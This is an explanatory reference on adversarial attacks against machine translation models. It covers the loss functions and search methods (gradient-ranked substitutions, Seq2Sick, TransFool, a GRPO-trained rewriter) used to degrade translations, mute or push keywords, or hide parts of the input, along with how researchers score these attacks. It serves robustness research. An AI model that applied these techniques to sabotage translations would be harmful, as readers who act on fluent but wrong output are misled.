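# Untargeted, targeted and omission attacks on machine translation

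## How machine translation works and what an attack on it is

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one natural language into another. For decades the leading systems were statistical and relied on counts from large collections of human translations. In the 2010s they were replaced by systems that use a single neural network for the whole translation. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) lists Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon among the companies that used such networks in their products. People now also use general-purpose large language models to translate.

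An attack on a translation system is a deliberate change to the input text that makes the output serve the attacker. The attacker does not modify the network itself. The goal may be to make the translation worse, to remove a chosen word from the output or add one to it, or to leave part of the input untranslated.

### One token at a time

Software first splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. In the classic design, an encoder turns the source sentence's embeddings into a representation of the sentence, and a decoder generates the translation from it. At each step, the decoder uses this representation and the target tokens generated so far to compute a probability for each token in the target vocabulary. The system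 picks one token, appends it to the translation and runs the decoder again.

The loop stops when the system picks the end-of-sequence token. This token is an ordinary vocabulary entry with its own probability, so an input that raises that probability too early cuts the translation short. A large language model that translates on request runs the same loop without a separate encoder. The instruction, the source text and the unfinished translation are all in one sequence.

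Write x for the source text and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of a translation y. The probability of the whole translation is then a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A system would ideally return the most probable translation, but it cannot check every possible one. Stahlberg points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible twenty-token outputs than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding therefore takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss a more probable translation. Suppose the first token could be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and that the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a translation of probability 0.18, although choosing B would have allowed one of probability 0.36.

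Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several unfinished translations at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step, and B ranks higher after the second. *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a beam of four produces significantly better translations than greedy decoding but runs 25 to 50% slower. Much wider beams often make translations worse again. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) calls this effect, known as the "beam search curse", paradoxical. It is less surprising because a model's most probable output may not be the best translation.

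The same probabilities also measure how far a model is from producing any particular output, including one that it would never choose. This measure is the log-loss:

J(x, y) = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | y₁, x) − log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) − …

Training lowers the log-loss of human translations. A token the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and a token it gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most attackers who can compute the loss look for an input that raises it for a good translation or lowers it for a bad translation they want.

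### Adversarial inputs and what the attacker can see

An adversarial input, written x', is the altered text that the attacker submits in place of the original x. The model under attack is called the victim model and written f, so f(x) is the original translation and f(x') is the adversarial translation. Almost every attack puts some limit on x', because anyone can get a strange translation by submitting strange text. The attacker may have to keep the meaning, make only a few edits, or produce text that a person could plausibly have written.

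How the attacker finds x' depends on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the input. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and read the translations. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) compares the two settings on models that read text character by character. To remove a chosen word from translations out of German, the gradient-guided attacker changed an average of 1.9 characters in successful attacks, while a black-box attacker that edited at random changed 6.5. The gradient-guided attacker also sent the model fewer queries, about 1,900 compared with 7,800. However, random editing is about the weakest black-box method, so these results overstate the advantage of gradients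 over a black-box attacker who uses the model's translations to choose edits.

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English sentences, rewarding it when the Italian translations got worse. They wanted to create harder test sets, but the method would also work for sabotage. The training used no gradients from the translation models. The rewards came from COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over two translation models, NLLB and Helsinki, the score on a 2025 benchmark fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Prompting the same language model to write something hard to translate, without this training, gave a score of 0.64.

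Ten native speakers of German then rated translations into German, a language the training had not used. They scored the translations of the original sentences 56.5 out of 100 for quality and those of the rewrites 41.3. An attacker may not need to query the intended victim, because a rewriter trained only on NLLB's translations also lowered the Helsinki model's score from 0.62 to 0.50.

A gradient only describes the effect of slight changes, which is a problem for white-box attackers because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. Attackers therefore usually compute the gradient g at the embedding of a source token a, which can be changed slightly, and use it to rank the real tokens that could replace a. For a candidate b with embedding e(b), the estimated change in the loss is (e(b) − e(a)) · g, so b ranks high if moving from a to b goes in the direction in which the loss rises.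 One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every candidate at every position. The attacker substitutes the highest-ranked valid token, checks the true loss and repeats. Other methods first move the embedding along the gradient and then replace it with the nearest embedding of a real token. Either way the estimate is rough, because swapping a token is a large step. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who ranked single-character changes this way, measured a correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and the true rise in loss. That is good enough for choosing which change to try next, but the attacker still has to check the true loss.

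Gradients do not pass through ordinary beam search, so Ebrahimi and colleagues computed theirs on a model that decoded greedily. An attack prepared that way can behave differently on a deployed system that uses beam search.

### The 2017 arrest

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. The Arabic caption wished people good morning. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

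Yotam Berger reported the case in the newspaper Haaretz a week later, and Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) quotes his article. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that the officers linked the false translation to the bulldozer, a type of vehicle that attackers had used before, and noticed the mistake only while questioning him. They then released him. The police confirmed the mistaken arrest, but according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), they would neither confirm nor deny the rest of the Haaretz account.

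The software made this error without being attacked, and the cause is unclear. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at Facebook, apologised for the company, but his statement in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* gives no cause. Magid says the two Arabic phrases differ by one letter, and Ebrahimi and colleagues, who open their paper with the case, also blame a mix-up between words one character apart. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and readers of Language Log disagreed about what the other word would be. Some proposed a verb meaning "slaughter", which is one letter away but does not quite match "hurt". Another found a rare dictionary sense of the word the man had used, "to attack by morning", which would not require any confusion of letters.

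The case does show that the harm in a mistranslation depends on what the reader does with it. Ebrahimi and colleagues remark that turning "good morning" into "attack them" is much worse than turning it into "fish bicycle". Readers can tell from nonsense that something went wrong, but not from a fluent sentence with the wrong content, like the one the police acted on.

Newer systems still produce errors of this sort. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta mistranslated the Kannada announcement into English as saying that he himself had "passed away yesterday", according to Gulf News' *Siddaramaiah ‘passed way’*. His government asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it became reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, according to The Week's *Meta apologises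 for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025).

### One notice, four bad translations

Take an invented road notice: "The bridge is open. Lorries may not cross it." A correct French translation is "Le pont est ouvert. Les camions ne peuvent pas le traverser." Four different attacks might produce these outputs instead:

- Garbled: "Pont le ouvert. Mai camions la croix pas." (No French reader could use this. "Mai" is the month of May and "croix" a cross.)
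- Muted "not": "Le pont est ouvert. Les camions peuvent le traverser." (Lorries may cross it.)
- Pushed "closed": "Le pont est fermé. Les camions ne peuvent pas le traverser." (The bridge is closed.)
- Omitted second sentence: "Le pont est ouvert." (The bridge is open.)

A driver who gets the garbled translation will probably ask someone. If "not" is muted, a lorry driver appears to have permission to drive onto a bridge that may not bear the weight. The omission is nearly as dangerous, although every remaining word is correct. Pushing "closed" into the translation sends cars on an unnecessary detour.

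Researchers cannot read thousands of outputs this way, so they rely on four automatic scores. Two compare a translation with either a human translation of the source, called a reference translation, or the model's original output. The other two mostly measure how much the attacker has changed the input.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference translation. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. For example, "Le pont est fermé" shares three of its four single words with "Le pont est ouvert", but only two of its three word pairs.

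chrF does something similar with sequences of characters, usually up to six, and also counts how much of the reference the output covers. If the output has "camion" where the reference has "camions", BLEU records a plain miss, while chrF gives credit for all six letters and all five pairs of neighbouring letters.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The distance from "Lorries may not cross it" to "Lorries may now cross it" is one, so a small distance does not guarantee that two texts mean the same thing.

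Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average log-loss per token, and low values suggest natural wording. Four tokens with a probability of one in ten each give a perplexity of 10. If a misspelling lowers one of those probabilities to one in 100,000, the perplexity rises to 100.

The bridge notice shows that word overlap is a poor measure of harm. Scored against the correct French translation, with full stops counted as words, the version with "closed" forced in gets a BLEU of 76, and the version with "not" removed gets 60. The omission gets 20, only because BLEU penalises short outputs. The garbled version gets 0 because it shares no run of four words with the correct translation. But "Le pont est ouvert. Il est interdit aux camions", which correctly says that the bridge is open and off limits to lorries, gets only 32, far below the version without "not", which would send a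 lorry across.

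## Why attacks on sequence outputs need definitions of their own

Researchers first worked out the goals of adversarial attacks for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Write C(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of attack:

- Untargeted: the attacker looks for an input x', similar to x, that gets any label except the correct one.
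- Targeted: the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and looks for a similar input x' with C(x') = t.

Untargeted attacks are easier, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Both definitions are still standard, and the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) formulates them as optimisation problems. The untargeted attacker maximises the loss on the correct label while keeping the change to the input below a fixed size. The targeted attacker looks for the smallest change that gives the target label t a higher score than every other label.

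These definitions work poorly for translation if each sentence is treated as a label. Any change to the translation would then count as a successful untargeted attack, even if the meaning stayed the same, and a targeted attack would have to produce one exact sentence, which is too strict. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) takes this approach, describing translation as a special case of classification with infinitely many labels.

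### Any different output

Suppose an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the output differs from a single reference translation. Most sentences would then count as successful attacks before the attacker had changed anything, because a model rarely reproduces a human translator's exact wording. Classifiers have a mild form of this problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* points out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong label needs no change for the other 20% of inputs.

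The attacker could instead be required to change the model's own output, so that f(x') ≠ f(x). A single different word in the output is then enough, even a swap of "the" for "a". In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked sequence-to-sequence models, such as translators and summarisers, but left this goal out as trivial. They write that their own method easily reaches 100% on it, and they cite an earlier method that succeeded on 98.8% of translations with one changed word.

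The 98.8% figure is hard to trace. Cheng and colleagues credit it to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the gradient-based ranking of character edits. But *HotFlip* tests only text classification, not translation, and reports a success rate of 98.16% on news articles. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the same point about speech recognition, where getting a system to write "test sentense" for "test sentence" is of little use to an attacker.

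A changed translation may still be correct, as the reworded bridge notice was, so researchers usually measure how much worse the translation got. Even *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, which treats translation as classification, does this. It reports that its attack reduced BLEU scores by up to 64% and chrF scores by up to 62% on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate. Since these losses are a matter of degree, unlike a right or wrong label, someone has to decide how large a loss counts as success.

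With such a loose goal, a skilled attacker can also score no better than a clumsy one. Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in the words of German sentences and scored the English translations. BLEU fell to 4.94 when they used gradients to choose the swaps and to 4.74 when they chose at random. Gradients helped more when the attacker could replace letters freely (4.50 with gradients, 6.87 at random), but the translations were ruined either way. They concluded that untargeted damage to such a brittle system is a poor way to compare attackers, and recommended attacks with a specific goal.

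### One chosen output

Read literally, the targeted definition requires the model to produce one particular sentence. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible outputs of 20 tokens, whereas ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. Cheng and colleagues argue that if each sequence counts as a label, the inputs that lead to the chosen one occupy "nearly zero volume" in the space the attacker has to search.

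The count of 10⁹⁴ possible sequences makes the task look harder than it is. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no attacker would want, and the model chooses one token at a time, from 50,000 options, twenty times. The task is still difficult because, under greedy decoding, every token of the chosen sentence must be the most probable one at its position. If an edited input achieved this at each position with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would produce the whole sentence about 1% of the time. An attacker who only wants one particular word in the output needs to succeed at just one position, and often it doesn't matter which.

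Most attackers also don't need an exact sentence. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered recordings so that speech translation models would output insults such as "Shame on you." They rejected word-for-word matching as "overly rigid", since "you should be ashamed of yourself" would serve just as well. Instead, they set a threshold for how similar an output had to be to the insult. They asked ChatGPT-4 for six rewordings of each insult, scored each rewording's similarity to the original, and used the lowest score as the threshold. On one of their measures, "Have you no shame?" scores 0.56 against "Shame on you", while a sentence about a late bus scores 0.05. The attacker's target is then a set of sentences whose size depends on the threshold.

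### When an edit changes the correct answer

A slight change to a picture of a cat leaves the correct label the same, but changing one letter in a sentence can change its correct translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of German "Nacht" (night) and "nackt" (nude). A model that outputs "nude" after this edit has translated the word correctly. They therefore allowed an edit only if it produced a string that was not in the model's vocabulary.

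In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) found that much of the earlier work had ignored whether a perturbation changes the meaning of the source. They point out that without this check, "he's very friendly" counts as a valid adversarial version of "he's very adversarial". The translations of these two sentences will differ greatly, but both may be correct. Most attacks assume that the correct translation of x is still correct for x', which is called the label-preserving assumption, and Michel and colleagues wanted researchers to test it.

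Their criterion is that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. To apply it, they add two numbers between 0 and 1: the similarity of x' to x, and the share of its quality score that the translation has lost. The attack succeeds if the sum is above 1. An edit that leaves the source 0.85 similar to the original must therefore lower the translation's score by more than 15%. The rule depends on how well the similarity measure captures meaning. A measure based on overlapping characters would barely fall if "Nacht" (night) were changed to "nackt" (naked).

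### Are sequence models harder to attack?

Cheng and colleagues also drew a general conclusion from the difficulty of these attacks. They call sequence-to-sequence models "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, for four reasons:

1. Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount.
2. People can see a changed word, whereas small changes to pixels are invisible.
3. The number of possible outputs is almost infinite.
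4. Some sentences are impossible for a model to generate.

There is good evidence that discrete input makes the search harder. Cheng and colleagues first tried letting the embeddings take any value and replacing each with the nearest real word at the end. All 100 attempts to force chosen words into a summary this way failed.

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, found something similar with whole sentences. They took a dialogue model trained on technical-support chats and tried to make it produce 500 ordinary replies and 1,000 malicious ones. When they could adjust the input embeddings freely, they got 95% of the ordinary replies and 7.2% of the malicious ones. In a variant that pushed the inputs towards real words, the rates were 63.4% and 1.7%. When they converted those inputs into real words, both rates were zero.

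However, the model had already given each of the 500 ordinary replies to a real message in the test data, so inputs that produced them existed, and the search found none. The zero therefore reflects a weak search method and is little evidence of whether the model is safe. Cheng and colleagues got much further by returning to real words after every step. They forced one chosen word into every translation they attacked, changing fewer than two words on average.

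Whether an edit is visible matters less in translation than in most other uses of text. Some of the edits in *Seq2Sick* are glaring, such as changing "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water." But only someone who reads the source language will notice, and people often use machine translation because they cannot read it, like the police in the 2017 arrest. Readers can also understand a text despite visible edits. *HotFlip* reports that crowd workers sorting news articles by topic had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on versions whose altered characters had fooled the classifier.

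Speech recognition is a good test of whether having a vast number of possible outputs protects a model, because the output is a sentence but the input is continuous sound. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong transcriptions for each, and made DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network, produce every one exactly. The noise they added was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. Each extra character in the target required only about 0.1 decibels more noise. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) also reached 100% success on full sentences, with changes that were effectively imperceptible in a human study.

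DeepSpeech assigns characters to short slices of sound, which may make its output easier to control than a translator's. Liu and colleagues attacked models that translate speech token by token, and report that the attack can work for any target language. They made the task easier by using only five short target sentences and by allowing themselves to replace a target with a wording the model was more likely to produce, such as "Are you crazy?" for "Are you insane?" Still, these attacks on speech worked, so a large number of possible outputs is not enough to protect a model.

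Four results show how the type of input and the number of outputs combine:

| | Few possible outputs | Vast number of possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous input | Image classifiers, chosen label: almost 100% (earlier work cited by Cheng and colleagues) | Speech recogniser, exact phrase: 100% (Carlini and Wagner) |
| Discrete input | News classifier, any wrong topic: 98% (*HotFlip*) | Dialogue model, exact sentence: 0% (He and Glass) |

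The attacker failed only when the input was discrete and the goal was an exact target sentence. The comparison is rough because the goals differ, and the 98% also depends on which changes the attacker may make to the text. The news classifier read characters, and the attacker could change up to a tenth of them. *HotFlip* also attacked a sentiment classifier that read whole words, but allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two such changes, the attack fooled the classifier on just 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

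It is plausible that some sentences are impossible to generate, though Cheng and colleagues give no evidence of this. A model's last layer computes a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. Suppose the list has only one number, h, and three tokens get the scores h, −h and 0. The first token scores highest if h is positive, and the second if h is negative, so the third can never score higher than both of the others. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public language and translation models for such tokens. They found some in 13 models, but so few that the tokens were unlikely to affect quality.

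A model can also be unable to output a sentence even though it can output each of the sentence's tokens, because no input makes every token the most probable one at its position. He and Glass tried every input in a small artificial task and found none that produced a malicious sentence under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With their real dialogue models, they could produce very few. But a system that samples tokens according to their probabilities can still output an unlikely sentence, and He and Glass found inputs that gave many of the malicious sentences a substantial probability.

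The four reasons make a fair case that it is hard to force an exact sentence out of a model by editing its input text, but not for the broader claim about sequence models. In the translation experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the success rate was 100% for one chosen word, 91% for two and 69.6% for three. The model was the same each time, so any single figure for its robustness would be misleading. For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires researchers to specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge before they measure robustness. Specifying the goal needs even more care for translation models because there are more goals to choose from.

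### Three categories of goal

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, divide attacks on translation models by what the attacker wants. They explain that an attacker can have various objectives because the output is a sentence and not a class. They describe three:

- Untargeted attacks keep the meaning of the source and make the model translate it wrongly.
- Targeted attacks also keep the meaning of the source, but push chosen keywords into the translation or mute them, which means making them disappear.
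- The attacks they propose hide part of the input, so that the model leaves it untranslated. These are called omission attacks here.

The first two categories go back to Ebrahimi and colleagues, who in 2018 distinguished "untargeted", "controlled" and "targeted" attacks. Their controlled attack mutes a word. Their targeted attack, which they called a "push", replaces a word with a chosen one, as when "therapist" becomes "psychopath". In 2024, Sadrizadeh and colleagues called both attacks targeted, and in their version of pushing, the new word doesn't have to replace a particular old one. Their use of "targeted" is therefore broader than Ebrahimi's, and a success rate for "targeted attacks" means little unless the reader knows which kind the researchers tested. The terms muting, replacing and pushing distinguish the three attacks.

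Omission attacks came later. Sadrizadeh and colleagues present theirs as a new type, but they name a close predecessor from 2020, in which Wallace and colleagues looked for a snippet of text that makes a model ignore whatever follows it. An omission attack reverses the untargeted definition. The attacker adds a sentence to a harmless text x to get x', and wants f(x') = f(x). If only changed outputs counted as successes, a perfect omission would count as a failure. This time the attacker also breaks the label-preserving assumption on purpose, because a correct translation of x' would include the added sentence.

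Sadrizadeh and colleagues think that hiding part of a text can be more dangerous than lowering its quality or changing keywords, but they do not measure harm. In the bridge notice, muting "not" was slightly more dangerous than the omission.

### A template for defining an attack

Four questions are enough to pin down most of these goals. The template is this reference's own arrangement and doesn't come from the papers, although each question reflects a choice that their authors had to make:

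1. Source constraint: what must the attacker respect in the input?
2. Required change: what must become true of the output?
3. Required stability: what must stay the same in the output?
4. Comparison text: which text does the researcher compare the output with?

Here are the answers for an untargeted attack on an image classifier and for an attack that mutes "not" in the bridge notice:

| | Untargeted attack on a classifier | Muting "not" in the notice |
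|---|---|---|
| Source constraint | The picture looks the same | English readers still understand that lorries may not cross |
| Required change | The label is wrong | The French no longer contains the negation |
| Required stability | None | The rest of the notice reads as before |
| Comparison text | The correct label | The model's original translation |

A classifier's label has no other parts to keep stable, but a translated sentence does, and requiring them to stay stable separates a precise attack from a crude one. The garbled French notice, "Pont le ouvert. Mai camions la croix pas", fails as a muting attack because it still contains "pas". Deleting that word would remove the negation but leave the notice garbled. If the researcher checked only whether the negation was gone, this nonsense would count as a success, as would the fluent sentence that would lead a lorry driver onto the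 bridge.

The choice of comparison text can reverse a result. The shortened translation of the bridge notice, "Le pont est ouvert.", scored 20 on BLEU against the full French translation. An attacker trying to hide the second sentence wants a translation of the first sentence alone, and against that text the same output scores 100.

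## Untargeted attacks that make the whole translation worse

An untargeted attacker wants a bad translation and doesn't care which errors it contains. Researchers still need a test that a program can run, and they have used four, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

- Any change: f(x') differs from f(x), even by one word.
- Higher loss: the model gives the reference translation a lower probability than before.
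- A set fall in score: BLEU or chrF drops by a chosen share, usually half.
- No overlap: f(x') has a different word from f(x) at every position.

The order is only rough. If the probability of a correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises, but greedy decoding still picks that token and the translation stays the same. Most attackers therefore use the loss to guide their search and one of the other tests to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

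### A different word at every position

The no-overlap test comes from *Seq2Sick*. Cheng and colleagues wrote a loss for it in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. Let s_t be the token at position t of the original translation, and z_t(w) the logit of token w at that position when the model reads the altered input. The attacker minimises

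L = Σ_t max{ −ε, z_t(s_t) − max_{w ≠ s_t} z_t(w) }

Each term compares the original token's score with that of its highest-scoring rival. If the original token scores 5 and the rival 3, the term is 2. If an edit changes those scores to 3 and 4, the difference is −1 and the rival now ranks above the original token. The number ε (zero or more) sets how much of the rival's lead counts toward the attacker's objective. With ε = 0, a position stops counting as soon as the rival overtakes the original token, so the search turns to positions where the original token is still ahead.

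The log-loss has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by 4.6, although the token was already unlikely to be chosen, while cutting a probability from 0.99 to 0.5 raises it by only 0.7. Michel and colleagues instead maximised the sum of log(1 − p), where p is the probability of each reference token given the correct tokens before it. The first cut raises this sum by 0.01 and the second raises it by 3.9.

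Cheng and colleagues also had to limit the edits. They added a group lasso penalty on how far each word's embedding moves, which leaves most words unchanged instead of moving all of them slightly. A second penalty keeps the moved embeddings close to those of real words.

Cheng and colleagues attacked an English-to-German model on 500 sentences averaging 11.5 words. The attack succeeded on 89.4% of them and changed an average of 3.5 words, almost a third of the sentence. Against a summariser, it succeeded on 86% of inputs and changed an average of 2.2 words in inputs averaging 30. They report a BLEU score of 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the altered summariser inputs against the originals. The corresponding figure for translation is 0.35. If they computed it the same way, many of the altered English sentences had little in common with the originals.

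The test is also weaker than the goal Cheng and colleagues describe, which is an output that shares no words with the original. It only compares words at the same position. Suppose an attack on the bridge notice made the model add one word at the start, giving "Donc le pont est ouvert. Les camions ne peuvent pas le traverser." ("So the bridge is open. Lorries may not cross it.") Every later word moves one place to the right, so every position holds a different word and the attack counts as a complete success. Yet the meaning hasn't changed, and the BLEU score against the original translation is 92 if capital letters are ignored.

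Something similar happens in one of their own examples, where the original translation is "Ein Kind im Wasser." (A child in the water.) The adversarial translation begins "Kinder sind in der Wasser" (roughly "Children are in the water"), and "Wasser" only moves from fourth place to fifth. Meanwhile, the dangerous version of the bridge notice, without "not", fails the test because its first seven tokens are unchanged.

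### Damage to the source and damage to the translation

A fall in BLEU or chrF is a better test, but it ignores what the attacker did to the source. Michel and colleagues' rule, that the translation must lose more than the source does, takes both into account. Let s_src(x, x') be the similarity between the original and altered source, and s_tgt(y, ·) the similarity of a translation to the reference y, both between 0 and 1. The relative damage to the translation is

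d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, f(x)) − s_tgt(y, f(x'))] / s_tgt(y, f(x))

or zero if the translation didn't get worse. The success score is

S = s_src + d_tgt

An attack succeeds if S is above 1. Because d_tgt divides the drop in score by the original score, it can be compared between hard and easy languages. For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both count as 25%. Michel and colleagues recommend publishing both parts of S, and using S itself only where a single number is needed.

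They tried the rule on translation into English from French, German and Czech. A gradient-guided attacker replaced three words per sentence under one of three restrictions:

- Unconstrained: any word in the vocabulary may replace the original. "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?) became "construisant faire cela ?", which starts with "building".
- Nearest neighbours: the new word must be among the ten with the closest embeddings. Here the attacker chose "interrogez" (interrogate).
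- Character swaps: the attacker may only swap neighbouring letters inside the word, which gave "Puorquoi". If that can't produce a string outside the vocabulary, the attacker repeats the last letter.

These results are for French, with a Transformer that took pieces of words as input. Most current translation models use the Transformer design. Both similarities are chrF scores.

| Restriction | s_src | d_tgt | S |
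|---|---|---|---|
| Character swaps | 0.880 | 0.179 | 1.06 |
| Unconstrained | 0.727 | 0.253 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.765 | 0.186 | 0.95 |

The unconstrained attack damages the translation far more than the other attacks do, but it damages the source even more than the translation, so it averages below 1. Character swaps were the only attack that averaged above 1 for every language and model, though by a small margin.

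The choice of attack also changed which model looked more robust. Among models that read whole words, the French-to-English Transformer lost less than an older recurrent network (an LSTM) under character swaps (21.8% compared with 23.6%) but more under nearest-neighbour replacements (18.6% compared with 15.2%).

### How well chrF tracks meaning

Michel and colleagues chose chrF because it agreed best with human judgment. Annotators rated the similarity in meaning of 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations on a scale from 0 to 5. The correlation between chrF and these ratings was 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English. The correlations were 0.440 and 0.478 for METEOR, a score that gives credit for synonyms, and 0.415 and 0.357 for BLEU.

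Being the best of three doesn't make chrF a good measure of meaning. A correlation of 0.586 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. For character swaps alone the correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.606 for nearest neighbours, so chrF was least reliable on the attack that it ranked first. (Part of the reason may be that sentences with swapped letters all resemble their originals to a similar degree, which leaves little variation to explain.)

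Michel and colleagues acknowledge that a score that counts characters may also favour attacks that only rearrange them. When they used METEOR, nearest-neighbour replacements preserved the Czech and German sources better than character swaps did, but not the French. It is still plausible that swaps preserve meaning best, since people can usually read a word with two letters swapped.

Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. But a pair scoring above 78 doesn't necessarily have the same meaning. For example, "Lorries may now cross it" gets a higher chrF against "Lorries may not cross it" than "Trucks may not cross it" does.

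chrF can also miss damage to the translation. One attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the model's output changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." Michel and colleagues list this attack as unsuccessful, with a d_tgt of zero. The new output omits the month, but chrF measured no damage because the reference happened to begin with "This is".

### Can untargeted tests tell attackers apart?

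Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a gradient-guided attacker with a random one across three source languages and four types of edit. The gradient-guided attacker did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.7 BLEU points. Both attackers destroyed most of the German model's translation quality, reducing its BLEU score from about 32 to 7 or less.

However, these attackers were allowed to edit every word in the sentence. Random typing is then enough to ruin a translation, so skill adds little. This objection is weaker when the attacker can make only a few changes and must preserve the meaning, because some untargeted attacks then succeed about twice as often as others.

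### TransFool

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, count an attack as successful if the BLEU score of the translation falls below half its original value. The attacker looks for the altered sentence that minimises

L_Adv + α L_Sim + β L_LM

- L_Adv is the average log-probability that the victim model gives to the reference tokens. Lowering it raises the victim's log-loss.
- L_Sim is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of each original token and its replacement. It is zero for an unchanged token.
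- L_LM is the log-loss per token of a separate language model on the altered sentence, which stands in for fluency.

The weights α and β set how much similarity and fluency count. Sadrizadeh and colleagues chose 20 and 1.8 by experiment.

Earlier attacks compared words using the translation model's own embeddings. TransFool uses those of the language model, because they reflect meaning better, and an extra trained layer converts one kind into the other. Each round then has three steps:

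1. Move all the embeddings a small distance in the direction that lowers the total loss.
2. Replace each one with the most similar real token. Most return to the original token and a few become something else.
3. If this sentence hasn't come up before, translate it. Stop if its BLEU is at most 40% of the original, and otherwise carry on, for up to 500 rounds.

If the sentence has come up before, the search continues from the embeddings as they were before step 2, because it could otherwise keep returning to the same few sentences.

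TransFool succeeded on 69% of English-to-French sentences against Marian, a family of open translation models, compared with 37% for the nearest-neighbour attack and 27% for a version of *Seq2Sick* adapted to the same goal. Across French, German and Chinese, on both Marian and the multilingual model mBART50, TransFool's success rate ranged from 57.5% to 74%, and it changed between 8% and 14% of the tokens.

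The attacker didn't need the victim's gradients either. Sadrizadeh and colleagues prepared attacks on Marian and queried the victim, mBART50, only to check the BLEU score. The attacks succeeded on 70% of English-to-French sentences, with an average of 27 queries per sentence. WSLS, a black-box attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, succeeded on 56% with 1,423 queries. Attacks prepared on a model for German also worked on models for French, and vice versa, with success rates above 60%.

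In one successful attack, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence that begins "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". The French translation then said that Quebec, "which is part of" the country's biggest experiment, "has" 5,000 drivers. This is a real failure, because the translation omits both "the most eager" and the enlisting, and the model had translated the original sentence much better. But the attack also broke the label-preserving assumption. The reference still says Oregon, so even a perfect translation of the new sentence would lose some of its score.

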